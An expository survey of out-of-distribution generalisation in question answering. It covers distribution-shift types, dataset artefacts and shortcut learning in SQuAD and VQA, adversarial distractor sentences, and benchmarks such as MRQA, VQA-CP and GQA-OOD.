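# Out-of-distribution generalisation in question answering: do multi-task learning, adversarial training and data augmentation reduce reliance on spurious correlations?

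## Question answering tasks and what counts as distribution shift

Question answering is a natural language processing task in which a program answers questions in ordinary language. Most current programs are neural networks trained on large sets of questions with known answers. Questions are in-distribution if they come from the same source and process as the training questions, and out-of-distribution if either differs. Models usually do worse on out-of-distribution questions, partly because datasets contain artefacts, which are statistical regularities that come from how people built the dataset rather than from the task. A model can score well by exploiting these artefacts. Researchers have tried to remedy this with multi-task learning (training one model on several tasks at once), adversarial training (training a model, in any of several ways, against material or opponents designed to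 make it fail) and data augmentation (adding automatically altered or generated examples to the training data). A remedy may raise out-of-distribution accuracy without reducing the model's reliance on artefacts, or reduce that reliance without raising accuracy, so the two effects need separate evidence.

### Three settings

In extractive reading comprehension, the model receives a question and a passage and selects a span of words from the passage as its answer. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, introduced the best-known dataset of this type, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. They paid online crowdworkers to write over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one paragraph mentions water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

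In open-domain question answering, the system receives a question but no passage. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) gives the example "Who composed the music for the first Harry Potter film?" A retrieval-based system searches a document collection such as Wikipedia and then reads what it finds. A closed-book system answers from what its parameters stored during training.

Visual question answering pairs each question with an image. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 760,000 questions about photographs and clip-art scenes, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and had ten people answer each one.

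### How the scores work

Reading comprehension has two standard scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the share of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, and

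F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference is "Denver Broncos" and the model predicts "Broncos", exact match is 0. The single predicted word occurs in the reference, so precision is 1. Only one of the two reference words occurs in the prediction, so recall is 0.5, and F1 is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. F1 counts shared words regardless of meaning, so "Denver Nuggets", a basketball team, would earn 0.5. When several people have supplied reference answers, the scorer keeps the best F1 for each question and then averages over questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one annotator's answers against the others', they got only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, mostly because annotators disagreed about inessential words.

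The standard visual question answering score compares the model's answer with those of the ten annotators:

score = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

Agrawal and colleagues average this over all ten ways of leaving one annotator out. An answer that exactly three people gave therefore earns 0.9, because three of the ten subsets leave out one of those people and give the answer only two thirds. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) uses the same basic formula a decade later, but the formula has known faults. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that a system which always says "yes" scores 71% on yes/no questions, although "yes" makes up only 58.83% of the yes/no answers for photographs. When annotators split on a question, "yes" and "no" can both earn full marks.

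### What can shift

Write x for everything the model receives (the question, plus its passage or image if there is one) and y for the answer. The probability of an example then has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

Distribution shift is any difference in p(x, y) between training and test data. This joint distribution is the product of p(x), which is how often an input occurs, and p(y | x), which is how likely each answer is to be correct given the input and in effect describes the task. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review covering several hundred experiments, classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

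Under covariate shift, only the input distribution, p(x), changes. For example, a model trained on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs may be tested on questions about Amazon product reviews. The vocabulary and topics are new, but the correct answer is still the span of text that answers the question.

The answer distribution p(y) can also change. In the visual dataset, "2" makes up 26.04% of the numerical answers, but a test set of crowd scenes would have far fewer answers of "2". Since p(y) is the sum of p(x) · p(y | x) over all inputs, it changes when either factor does. In visual question answering, the most important change is in the distribution of answers within a question type, such as "How many...". The VQA-CP benchmark deliberately makes this change to penalise models that follow the language prior, the answer suggested by the question alone.

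When p(y | x) changes, the same input has a different correct answer. "When was the last time states were created?" has the answer 1959 in the United States and 1 October 1996 in Nigeria. Time has the same effect: the right reply to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. Zhang and Choi estimate that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, an open-domain dataset of Google queries, depend on when or where someone asks them. Giving a retrieval system an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia did not solve the problem. Its accuracy was still about 15 percentage points lower on questions whose answers had changed than on those whose answers had not. (The 2022 taxonomy calls a change in p(y | x) "label shift", a term that many other authors reserve for a change in p(y). "Concept shift" is less ambiguous.)

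How a shift is classified depends on what x includes. Zhang and Choi also tried adding "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo" to the question. Once the question includes the date, its correct answer no longer changes, and the only remaining shift is a covariate shift in which dates people ask about. In visual question answering, the correct number of pizza slices for a given question and image is the same in any dataset, but the most likely number given only the question varies between datasets. A model that ignores the image therefore turns a covariate shift into a harder problem.

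Shifts also differ in origin. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, use "dataset shift" for the difference between two related datasets when nobody has artificially edited the examples. Their illustration is one test set from Wikipedia articles and another from Amazon reviews, possibly with a different crowdsourcing process. Artificial perturbation starts from existing examples and alters them, for instance by swapping, inserting or deleting characters or words. Dropping a letter to get "What causes precipitaton to fall?" leaves the answer "gravity" untouched. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, write the two corresponding accuracies for a model f as

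out-of-distribution accuracy = the probability that f(x) = y, for (x, y) from a new distribution D′;

adversarial robustness = the probability that f(x + δ) = y, for (x, y) from the original distribution D,

where δ is the small change to x that most increases the model's error. Since one quantity varies the source of the examples and the other varies the examples themselves, a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the other.

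Identifying a distribution shift requires knowing the training data. Modern models learn first from huge amounts of general text (pretraining) and then from a question answering dataset (fine-tuning). "Out-of-distribution" normally means different from the fine-tuning data. If the pretraining text is not public, only the developer can check whether it contained something close to the test set. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls such cases "assumed shift".

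### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the answer that holds in the training data but not in the task as a whole. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), from a neighbouring field, formalises this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target y that the core part lacks. In deployment, y is independent of the spurious part given the core part. For example, in a reading comprehension dataset where most answers appear near the start of the passage, a sentence's position is a spurious feature, and whether the sentence answers the question is the core feature.

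Spurious correlations have two sources, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Some exist in the world, as when water birds tend to appear against water. Others, including artefacts, arise from how people sampled the data. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove either kind.

A shortcut is a learned rule that uses a spurious correlation to predict the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates one with a small network that tells stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. The training images could not distinguish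 these two rules, since both fit them perfectly. Images that break the location rule, such as a star at the top left, are counterexamples. Researchers also call them minority examples when they are rare in the training data.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that pass in-distribution tests and fail out-of-distribution ones. An out-of-distribution test reliably detects a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation that the shortcut relies on. Randomising the size of the stars and moons, for example, would expose a network that tells them apart by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) but not one that uses their location.

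In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) define a feature as spurious if even one legitimate example of the question answering task contradicts it, whether or not that example appears in the training data or the out-of-distribution test data. A feature can therefore be consistent with both datasets and still be spurious. This can happen when the datasets share a collection method or have annotators with similar backgrounds, and so share artefacts. If answers come early in both, for example, a model that favours early sentences will score higher on both, and on the out-of-distribution set it may even beat a model that relies less on answer position. Mikula and colleagues therefore also measure prediction bias, the gap in a model's accuracy between examples that a given shortcut can solve and examples that it cannot.

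Taken literally, their definition is very strict. "Who" questions usually ask for a person, but "Who won Super Bowl 50?" asks for a team, so expecting a person's name would count as spurious even though it is reasonable. In practice, the issue is how heavily a model relies on a cue when the passage supports a different answer. Part of the accuracy gap may also arise because some questions are harder, so Mikula and colleagues compute the same gap for human annotators as a baseline.

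### Two test beds for reading comprehension

Much of the evidence on reading comprehension comes from two collections of test data. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition on 18 existing English datasets, all converted to one extractive format. Entrants could train on six datasets and use development examples from another six only to check their systems. The last six stayed secret until the final evaluation, which ranked systems by average F1 over the 12 datasets not used for training.

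| Role | Dataset | Source of questions | Source of passages | Question written independently of passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | No |
| Training | NewsQA | Crowdworkers | News articles | Yes |
| Training | TriviaQA | Trivia sites | Web snippets | Yes |
| Training | SearchQA | Jeopardy! quiz show | Web snippets | Yes |
| Training | HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | No |
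| Training | Natural Questions | Search logs | Wikipedia | Yes |
| Development | BioASQ | Domain experts | Science articles | Yes |
| Development | DROP | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | No |
| Development | DuoRC | Crowdworkers | Movie plots | Yes |
| Development | RACE | Domain experts | School examinations | No |
| Development | RelationExtraction | Templates | Wikipedia | Yes |
| Development | TextbookQA | Domain experts | Textbooks | No |
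| Hidden | BioProcess | Domain experts | Textbook | No |
| Hidden | ComplexWebQ | Crowdworkers | Web snippets | Yes |
| Hidden | MCTest | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' stories | No |
| Hidden | QAMR | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | No |
| Hidden | QAST | Domain experts | Lecture transcripts | No |
| Hidden | TREC | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | Yes |

The last column may matter as much as the topic. A crowdworker who writes a question with the passage on screen can borrow its wording, while someone typing a search query has not seen the passage. Average passage length also ranges from 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) in QAMR to 792 in TREC, even after the organisers cut every passage to its first 800 tokens.

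The conversion introduced some noise. Where a dataset did not mark the answer's position in the passage, the organisers accepted every occurrence of the answer string. For multiple-choice datasets, they removed the wrong options, which can leave a question with more than one defensible answer. A low score on one of these datasets may therefore be due partly to the conversion and not only to the model.

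In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach and tried to vary only the source text. They repeated SQuAD's collection procedure, with nearly the same interface, instructions and pay, on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They also matched the passage lengths. Each test set has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions, and they ran over 100 existing SQuAD models on them.

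The new Wikipedia set served as a control. A model can score lower on a new test set because earlier researchers may have tuned their models to the old one, because the distribution may have changed, or because a finite sample brings some random error. On new Wikipedia text, F1 differed from the original score by only 1.5 points on average, so neither tuning nor small departures from the original procedure could explain a large drop elsewhere. F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times set, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The new questions were not much harder for people. Members of the research team, who answered about 1,000 questions per set after practising on 500, dropped by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on the same three sets.

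Miller and colleagues then checked whether a change in the answer distribution caused the drop. The newspaper set has more answers that name a person than SQuAD does, and the Amazon set has more that are adjective phrases. Reweighting the original scores to match the new mix of answer types accounted for only a small fraction of the drop. They also found that a model's F1 on SQuAD predicts its F1 on the new sets almost linearly. A later measure, "effective robustness", builds on this relationship by measuring how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

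Awadalla and colleagues later combined the four sets with 11 of the MRQA datasets, which makes sense because the two designs have opposite weaknesses. The MRQA datasets differ from SQuAD in so many ways at once that the cause of a drop is hard to identify; human F1 alone differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA. With the four newer sets, it is much easier to attribute a drop to the source text, but their questions were produced in the same way as SQuAD's and probably share many of the same artefacts. A model could therefore keep its score on all four by relying on patterns it learned from the questions SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote.

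## Artefacts in reading comprehension

Many SQuAD questions allow a model to find the right span without understanding the question. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage mentions building activity in various palaces and churches, then lists Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692). "When" calls for a date, and a model can answer correctly by choosing the date closest to "St. Kazimierz Church", without connecting the dates to building activity.

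Most of the evidence that models follow such rules dates from 2017 to 2022 and concerns models fine-tuned on a single dataset. BiDAF is a small recurrent network, which processes text word by word. BERT and RoBERTa are larger, pretrained networks. Results for these models may not carry over to the large general-purpose models that came later.

### Hiding the question or the passage

A simple check for artefacts is to hide part of the input. If a model scores well without the question, the dataset does not test whether it understands questions. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran this check on five datasets. The passage-only version paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer. The question-only version replaced the passage with random text that contained the candidate answers in random places.

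| Dataset | Task | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Fill in a missing verb | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, names | Fill in a missing name | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | Fill in a missing person | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | Fill in a missing entity | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD | Select a span | 79.1 F1 | 4.0 F1 | 14.8 F1 |

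The model predicted the missing verbs slightly better without the story than with it. The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 artificial tasks, and passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of them. SQuAD was the exception, and Kaushik and Lipton said it was designed with unusual care.

Baselines that see only the question or only the passage can detect only shortcuts that use half of the input. The rule that solves the St. Kazimierz question needs the word "when" and the church's name from the question, and the dates from the passage. It fails when either half is hidden, just as real comprehension does, so a low score on these baselines cannot rule it out.

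Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, gave BiDAF only the first few words of each question. Its F1 on SQuAD fell from 77.2 with the full question to 44.6 with four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. With two words, it still scored at least 0.5 on 22.4% of the questions, often because the passage contained only one date or one person.

In SQuAD, the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question contained the answer 76.3% of the time. BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. In NewsQA, whose question writers saw a headline instead of the article, the share was only 46.3%. However, NewsQA passages also average about 30 sentences, compared with five in SQuAD, so any one sentence is less likely to contain the answer.

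Both rules failed on only 15.7% of SQuAD questions, and on these BiDAF's F1 fell to 45.2. Some of that fall is due to the selection, because the questions chosen were ones the model had got wrong when given only two words. The questions were also harder in themselves. Sugawara and colleagues annotated 30 questions from each group by hand and found that 47.8% of the valid questions in the hard group required outside knowledge, against 22.7% in the easy group.

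Weissenborn and colleagues built a simple model around the rule of matching type and nearby words. They started with a recurrent network that processed the passage without any information about the question, then added a feature marking whether each passage word appeared in the question. This feature raised F1 on SQuAD's development set from 58.2 to 71.8. Their finished system, FastQA, reached 77.1 on the test set, close to the 77.3 of the more elaborate BiDAF. When they inspected FastQA's answers by hand, the rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers and explained 35 of 55 errors. For instance, FastQA answered "Tibetan" instead of "Taoism" when asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged to support Buddhism.

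### The Jia and Liang attack

A model that relies on matching should fail when a passage contains a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Jia and Liang (2017) generated such sentences for SQuAD in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Their main procedure, AddSent, works as follows for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

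1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Invent a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The program has one stock answer for each of 26 types, and here it supplies "Central Park".
3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
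4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.
5. Append a surviving sentence to the end of the passage. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

Jia and Liang added sentences to passages without changing the questions or their correct answers. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a BiDAF ensemble correctly answered John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, it answered Jeff Dean.

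An attack by Jia and Liang reduced the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4 on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They used only four of these models to develop the attack, so they had not tuned it to the other twelve. The most resistant model fell to 46.6.

A second procedure, AddAny, does not require grammatical text. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them repeatedly, trying 20 other common words and every word of the question in each position. It keeps whichever word most reduces the model's expected F1. On four models, average F1 fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When Jia and Liang restricted the search to common words, F1 fell only to 46.1, so much of the drop came from repeating the question's own words.

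People's F1 score fell by 13.1 points on AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5. This drop overstates how misleading the added sentences are, because AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of each question, so an ordinary mistake on any version lowers the score. When Jia and Liang instead added one randomly chosen sentence, people lost only 3.4 points. The sixteen models lost nearly 29 points on this test, averaging about 47 F1.

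The errors also suggest that the models match words in the question to words in the passage. When a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it chose a span from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as answering the question. The ensemble did better when the original passage closely resembled the question. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it no longer got right.

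Attack sentences like these are rare in ordinary text, so the size of the drop does not predict accuracy on, for example, news articles. The drop does show that the models often could not tell a relevant sentence from a similar but irrelevant one, and retraining on the attack sentences did not reliably fix this.

### The documented artefacts

Mikula and colleagues collected seven features from earlier work and their own error analysis. One is how close the question words are to the answer. Jia and Liang's attack exploits this feature directly by placing a fake answer among words from the question.

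Word overlap between question and passage is closely related. Since SQuAD's crowdworkers could borrow the passage's wording, a model can look for the sentence that repeats the question. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, measure it as

overlap = |Q ∩ C| / |Q|,

the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage. One passage says that the iPod, besides being an entertainment device, has been accepted as a business device. The question "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" has an overlap of 4/14, or 0.29. BERT answered "entertainment", the very use that the question excludes.

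The effect of overlap on accuracy varied across SQuAD. On one held-out set, the smaller version of BERT got 80.7% exact match on questions with an overlap above 0.3 and 72.3% on the others, a gap of 8.4 points. On a second set, the gap was 2.3 points.

Mikula and colleagues measure keyword match as the similarity between the question and the answer, with rarer words given more weight. A model that uses this shortcut is more likely to select a span that repeats distinctive terms from the question, although an answer usually has to supply something the question does not contain.

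Matching entity type means choosing a person for "who", a place for "where" and a date for "when". This identifies the answer only if the passage contains just one candidate. Mikula and colleagues therefore count the entities of the expected type in each passage. They also record whether the answer comes before or after the question's subject, since a model could learn to look on only one side of the subject.

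Answer length is an artefact because SQuAD answers average only 2.6 words, so a model can do well by favouring short spans. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write questions while a model tried to answer them, and kept only the ones it got wrong. Answers then averaged 2.9 words when the model was BiDAF, 3.0 when it was BERT and 3.2 when it was RoBERTa. Fewer answers were dates, names or numbers than in SQuAD, as one would expect if the models were good at matching the type of answer to the question. The longest word sequence shared by question and passage also shrank, from an average of 3.0 words in SQuAD to between 2.0 and 2.2. However, the interface advised the crowdworkers to avoid words from the passage, so the models' mistakes do not fully account for this drop.

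Answer position is the easiest artefact to control in an experiment. About a third of SQuAD's training answers, 28,263 of 87,599, lie in the first sentence of the passage. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on only the examples with first-sentence answers, and it scored 37.5 F1 on the normal development set. Trained on a random sample of the same size, it scored 85.1. The first model scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was elsewhere.

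To check whether some other difference between the examples, such as topic or difficulty, explained the loss, Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each training passage. This left the questions and answers intact but scattered the answers' positions. F1 recovered to 81.9, so position was responsible for most of the loss. BERT also did poorly on SQuAD when every training answer was in the second sentence, with an F1 of only 43.1, and the same bias appeared in NewsQA and Natural Questions.

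They then tried to remove the bias without changing the data. During training, they combined the model's probability p for each answer position with a fixed prior b, which records how often answers fall in each sentence:

combined probability = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b).

Here softmax rescales the scores to sum to 1, and g(x) is a weight the model learns for each example. Since the prior already accounts for the pattern of positions, the model gains little by learning that pattern. At test time, Ko and colleagues discarded the prior and used p alone. F1 rose from 37.5 to 81.6, but only to 42.2 with the weight fixed at 1. The method requires someone to identify the artefact beforehand.

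These results show what BERT learns from an extreme training set. When Ko and colleagues trained it on all of SQuAD, it scored 88.7 on questions whose answers were in the first sentence and 88.6 on the others, so ordinary SQuAD training produced no visible position bias by this measure.

### Why models learn shortcuts first

A model trained on a dataset full of shortcuts could still learn real comprehension, because comprehension would fit the same examples. To study why models learn shortcuts instead, researchers need to know which questions a shortcut can solve, but existing datasets rarely include this information. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, also point to a lack of public challenge sets.

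Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, built two datasets from SQuAD in which every question has an easy and a hard version. For the 7,072 pairs in the entity-type dataset, they reworded the question by machine-translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English. The hard version keeps other entities of the same type as the answer in the passage, so the model has to recognise the paraphrase. The easy version deletes the sentences containing those entities. In the 8,514 pairs of the word-overlap dataset, the hard version gives the answer sentence only in reworded form, while the easy version also includes the original sentence, which closely matches the question.

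One study varied the share of easy question versions in the training data from 0% to 90%. As the share rose, BiDAF's F1 on the hard entity-type questions fell from 69% to 55%, while its score on the easy ones stayed fairly steady. To answer "When did Luther graduate?", the model had to link graduating to "received his master's degree in 1506" and ignore 1501, the year Luther entered university. BiDAF answered correctly when trained only on hard questions, but not when more than 70% of its training questions were easy.

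Lai and colleagues then trained BERT on each version separately to compare how hard they were to learn. BERT reached 90% F1 on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy version and 350 with the hard one. Lai and colleagues also masked part of BERT's last layer to limit the information available for the final prediction. To reach 91%, BERT needed 96 unmasked units for the easy questions and 384 for the hard ones.

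When models were trained on a mixture of easy and hard versions of the questions, their scores on the easy ones rose first. When 90% of BiDAF's training questions were easy, its score on the hard ones then barely changed for about 800 steps. When only 10% were easy, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and narrowed to 24 as the model improved on hard questions. Lai and colleagues suggest that this happens because each training step adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the total error fastest, which favours a simple rule that solves most questions. The few remaining errors may then be too small a part of the total to push the model towards a harder rule. The timing fits this explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly.

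One objection is that deleting the competing entities makes a question easier for any reader, whether or not they use a shortcut. Indeed, a wide gap remained on the entity-type dataset even when all the training questions were hard. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were still guessing among entities of the right type, so they made a variant in which random substitutions broke the link between question word and answer type. For example, the answer to a "who" question might be "America". After training on only hard questions, models scored about equally on the easy and hard versions, and the gap widened as the share of easy training questions grew.

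### Which shortcuts models prefer

Real datasets contain several shortcuts at once. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three of them: choosing an answer from the first sentence, choosing one from the sentence that shares the longest word sequence with the question, and choosing the only entity of the right type. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on examples that all three could solve, and tested them on examples that only one could solve. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models did best where only the first-sentence shortcut worked. They also relied on the other two to some extent, since they did better where only one of those worked than where no shortcut did.

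To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues estimated a description length. They trained a model on a small portion of the data, recorded how badly it predicted the next portion, added that portion to the training data and repeated the process. The total is

L = Σ −log₂ p(correct answer | question and passage),

where p comes from the model trained on the earlier portions. A lower total means that the answers are easier to learn.

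| Only shortcut that works | BERT, SQuAD | RoBERTa, SQuAD | BERT, Natural Questions | RoBERTa, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

The figures are in thousands of bits and are comparable only within a dataset. Position was the easiest shortcut to learn in three of the four cases, but RoBERTa learned word matching more easily on SQuAD. Shinoda and colleagues also plotted the training error around each solution and found that the preferred shortcuts tended to lie in wider, deeper valleys, which could make them easier to find during training. Each plot shows only two random directions in a space of more than a hundred million parameters, so this is weaker evidence than the description lengths.

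In multiple-choice reading comprehension, models can exploit words that appear unusually often in correct options. In RACE, the word that most strongly indicated a correct option was "and". Models at first favoured the option that shared the most words with the passage and question, but by the end of training they relied more on that word.

Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples among 5,000 SQuAD training questions. BERT's scores on examples with and without the position shortcut became equal when 70% of those questions were counterexamples. In the full SQuAD training set, about 68% of answers lie outside the first sentence, which may explain why Ko and colleagues found no such gap after ordinary training. The position shortcut, which models learn most readily, may therefore do little harm if the training data contain enough counterexamples.

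For word matching and type matching, a gap remained at almost every proportion. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mix of examples is not enough to remove these shortcuts. However, part of the gap may reflect harder questions.

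## Artefacts in visual question answering

In the original VQA dataset, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", so a model that has learned this can reach 41% accuracy on them by always answering "tennis", without looking at an image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives more examples of such language priors. The answer "2" is correct for 39% of "How many" questions, and answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%.

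Some priors come from the way people wrote the questions. The writers could see the image, and few people ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about a picture without one. As a result, the answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. Other priors reflect the world, where most bananas are yellow.

### Two images for every question

Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken these priors by finding a second image for each question. A crowdworker saw the question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, according to an image-recognition network. The worker then picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the new image had to show a woman. Ten other people then answered the question about the new image. The enlarged dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

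A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both images in a pair, so it should get at least one wrong. However, the balancing is incomplete. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, for example when they needed a banana that was not yellow. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer was the same for the new image as for the old one.

| Model | Original training and test data | Original training data, balanced test data | Balanced training data of the same size, balanced test data | All balanced training data, balanced test data |
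|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

MCB, which won the 2016 VQA competition, lost 6.2 points overall and 10.8 points on yes/no questions when tested on balanced data. Training on balanced data of the same size recovered about 2 points. Training on the full balanced set recovered more, but that set is also twice as large.

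The pairs also show how often a model changes its answer when the image changes. HieCoAtt, which weighs parts of the question and image by their relevance, gave both images the same answer in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. After training on balanced data, these figures were 49.4% and 17.7%. The model may have given some of the identical answers because the two images in a pair look alike and it missed the difference.

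### Reversing the priors

In VQA v2, the training and test questions share whatever priors remain, so learning them still helps a model on the test set. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, made the priors misleading by dividing the existing questions in both versions of the dataset differently between training and test sets. They called the results VQA-CP v1 and v2, for "changing priors".

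They first grouped the questions by question type (the opening words) and correct answer, keeping each group whole when splitting the data into training and test sets. Their procedure goes through the groups in turn and puts each one in the test set unless it is already in the training set. It then finds which words from the test groups' question types and answers are missing from the training groups, and adds the unassigned group with the most missing words to the training set. Once the test set holds about a third of the questions, all remaining groups go into the training set.

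Here is an invented example with 150 questions, in the order in which the procedure reaches the groups:

| Question type | Answer | Number of questions | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sport is | skiing | 30 | Test |
| What are they | eating | 20 | Test |
| What sport is | tennis | 60 | Training |
| What are they | skiing | 25 | Training |
| What is he | eating | 15 | Training |

1. "What sport is" with the answer "skiing" goes into the test set. The training set now lacks "what", "sport", "is" and "skiing".
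2. The tennis group supplies three of those words, more than any other group, so it goes into training.
3. "What are they" with the answer "eating" goes into the test set. The missing words are now "skiing", "are", "they" and "eating".
4. "What are they" with the answer "skiing" supplies three of these and goes into training.
5. The test set now has 50 of the 150 questions, so the last group goes into training, where it supplies "eating".

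A model that always answers "tennis" would score about 67% on the sport questions under a random split, but it scores 0 under this one. The word "skiing" still appears in the training set, as an answer to a different type of question. In the real VQA-CP v2, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues trained and tested existing models on both the ordinary split and the new one:

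| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question-only network | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Neural Module Network | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Stacked Attention Network | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The first model scores above 0 on VQA-CP only because annotators sometimes disagreed about the answer. MCB fell from 77.9% to 41.0% on yes/no questions, which is worse than random guessing, as expected if a model follows the training priors and the test set reverses them.

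VQA-CP, however, requires a model to give answers that it has never seen for that type of question, which is harder than resisting a common answer when the training data also contain exceptions. Part of the drop may therefore come from these unfamiliar combinations.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues also built a model, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the image from deciding what kind of answer the question calls for. It removes the question type before using the rest of the question to search the image, so the search cannot depend on which answer usually follows "What color". GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, 6.3 points more than the Stacked Attention Network it was based on. It scored 3.8 points less than that network on VQA v2, where following the priors still helps.

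### Rare answers in an ordinary dataset

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduces GQA-OOD, a benchmark that leaves the training data unchanged, partly because methods could exploit the known reversal in VQA-CP. It is based on GQA, a dataset of real photographs with questions generated by a program, and compares common and rare answers within narrow groups of questions, such as those about the colour of roses.

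For each group, they measured how evenly the answers were spread:

normalised entropy = −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log d,

where p(a) is the share of questions with answer a, and d is the number of different answers. The value is 1 if all the answers are equally common and approaches 0 if one dominates. They kept groups below 0.9 and called an answer rare if its count was at most 1.2 times the group's average.

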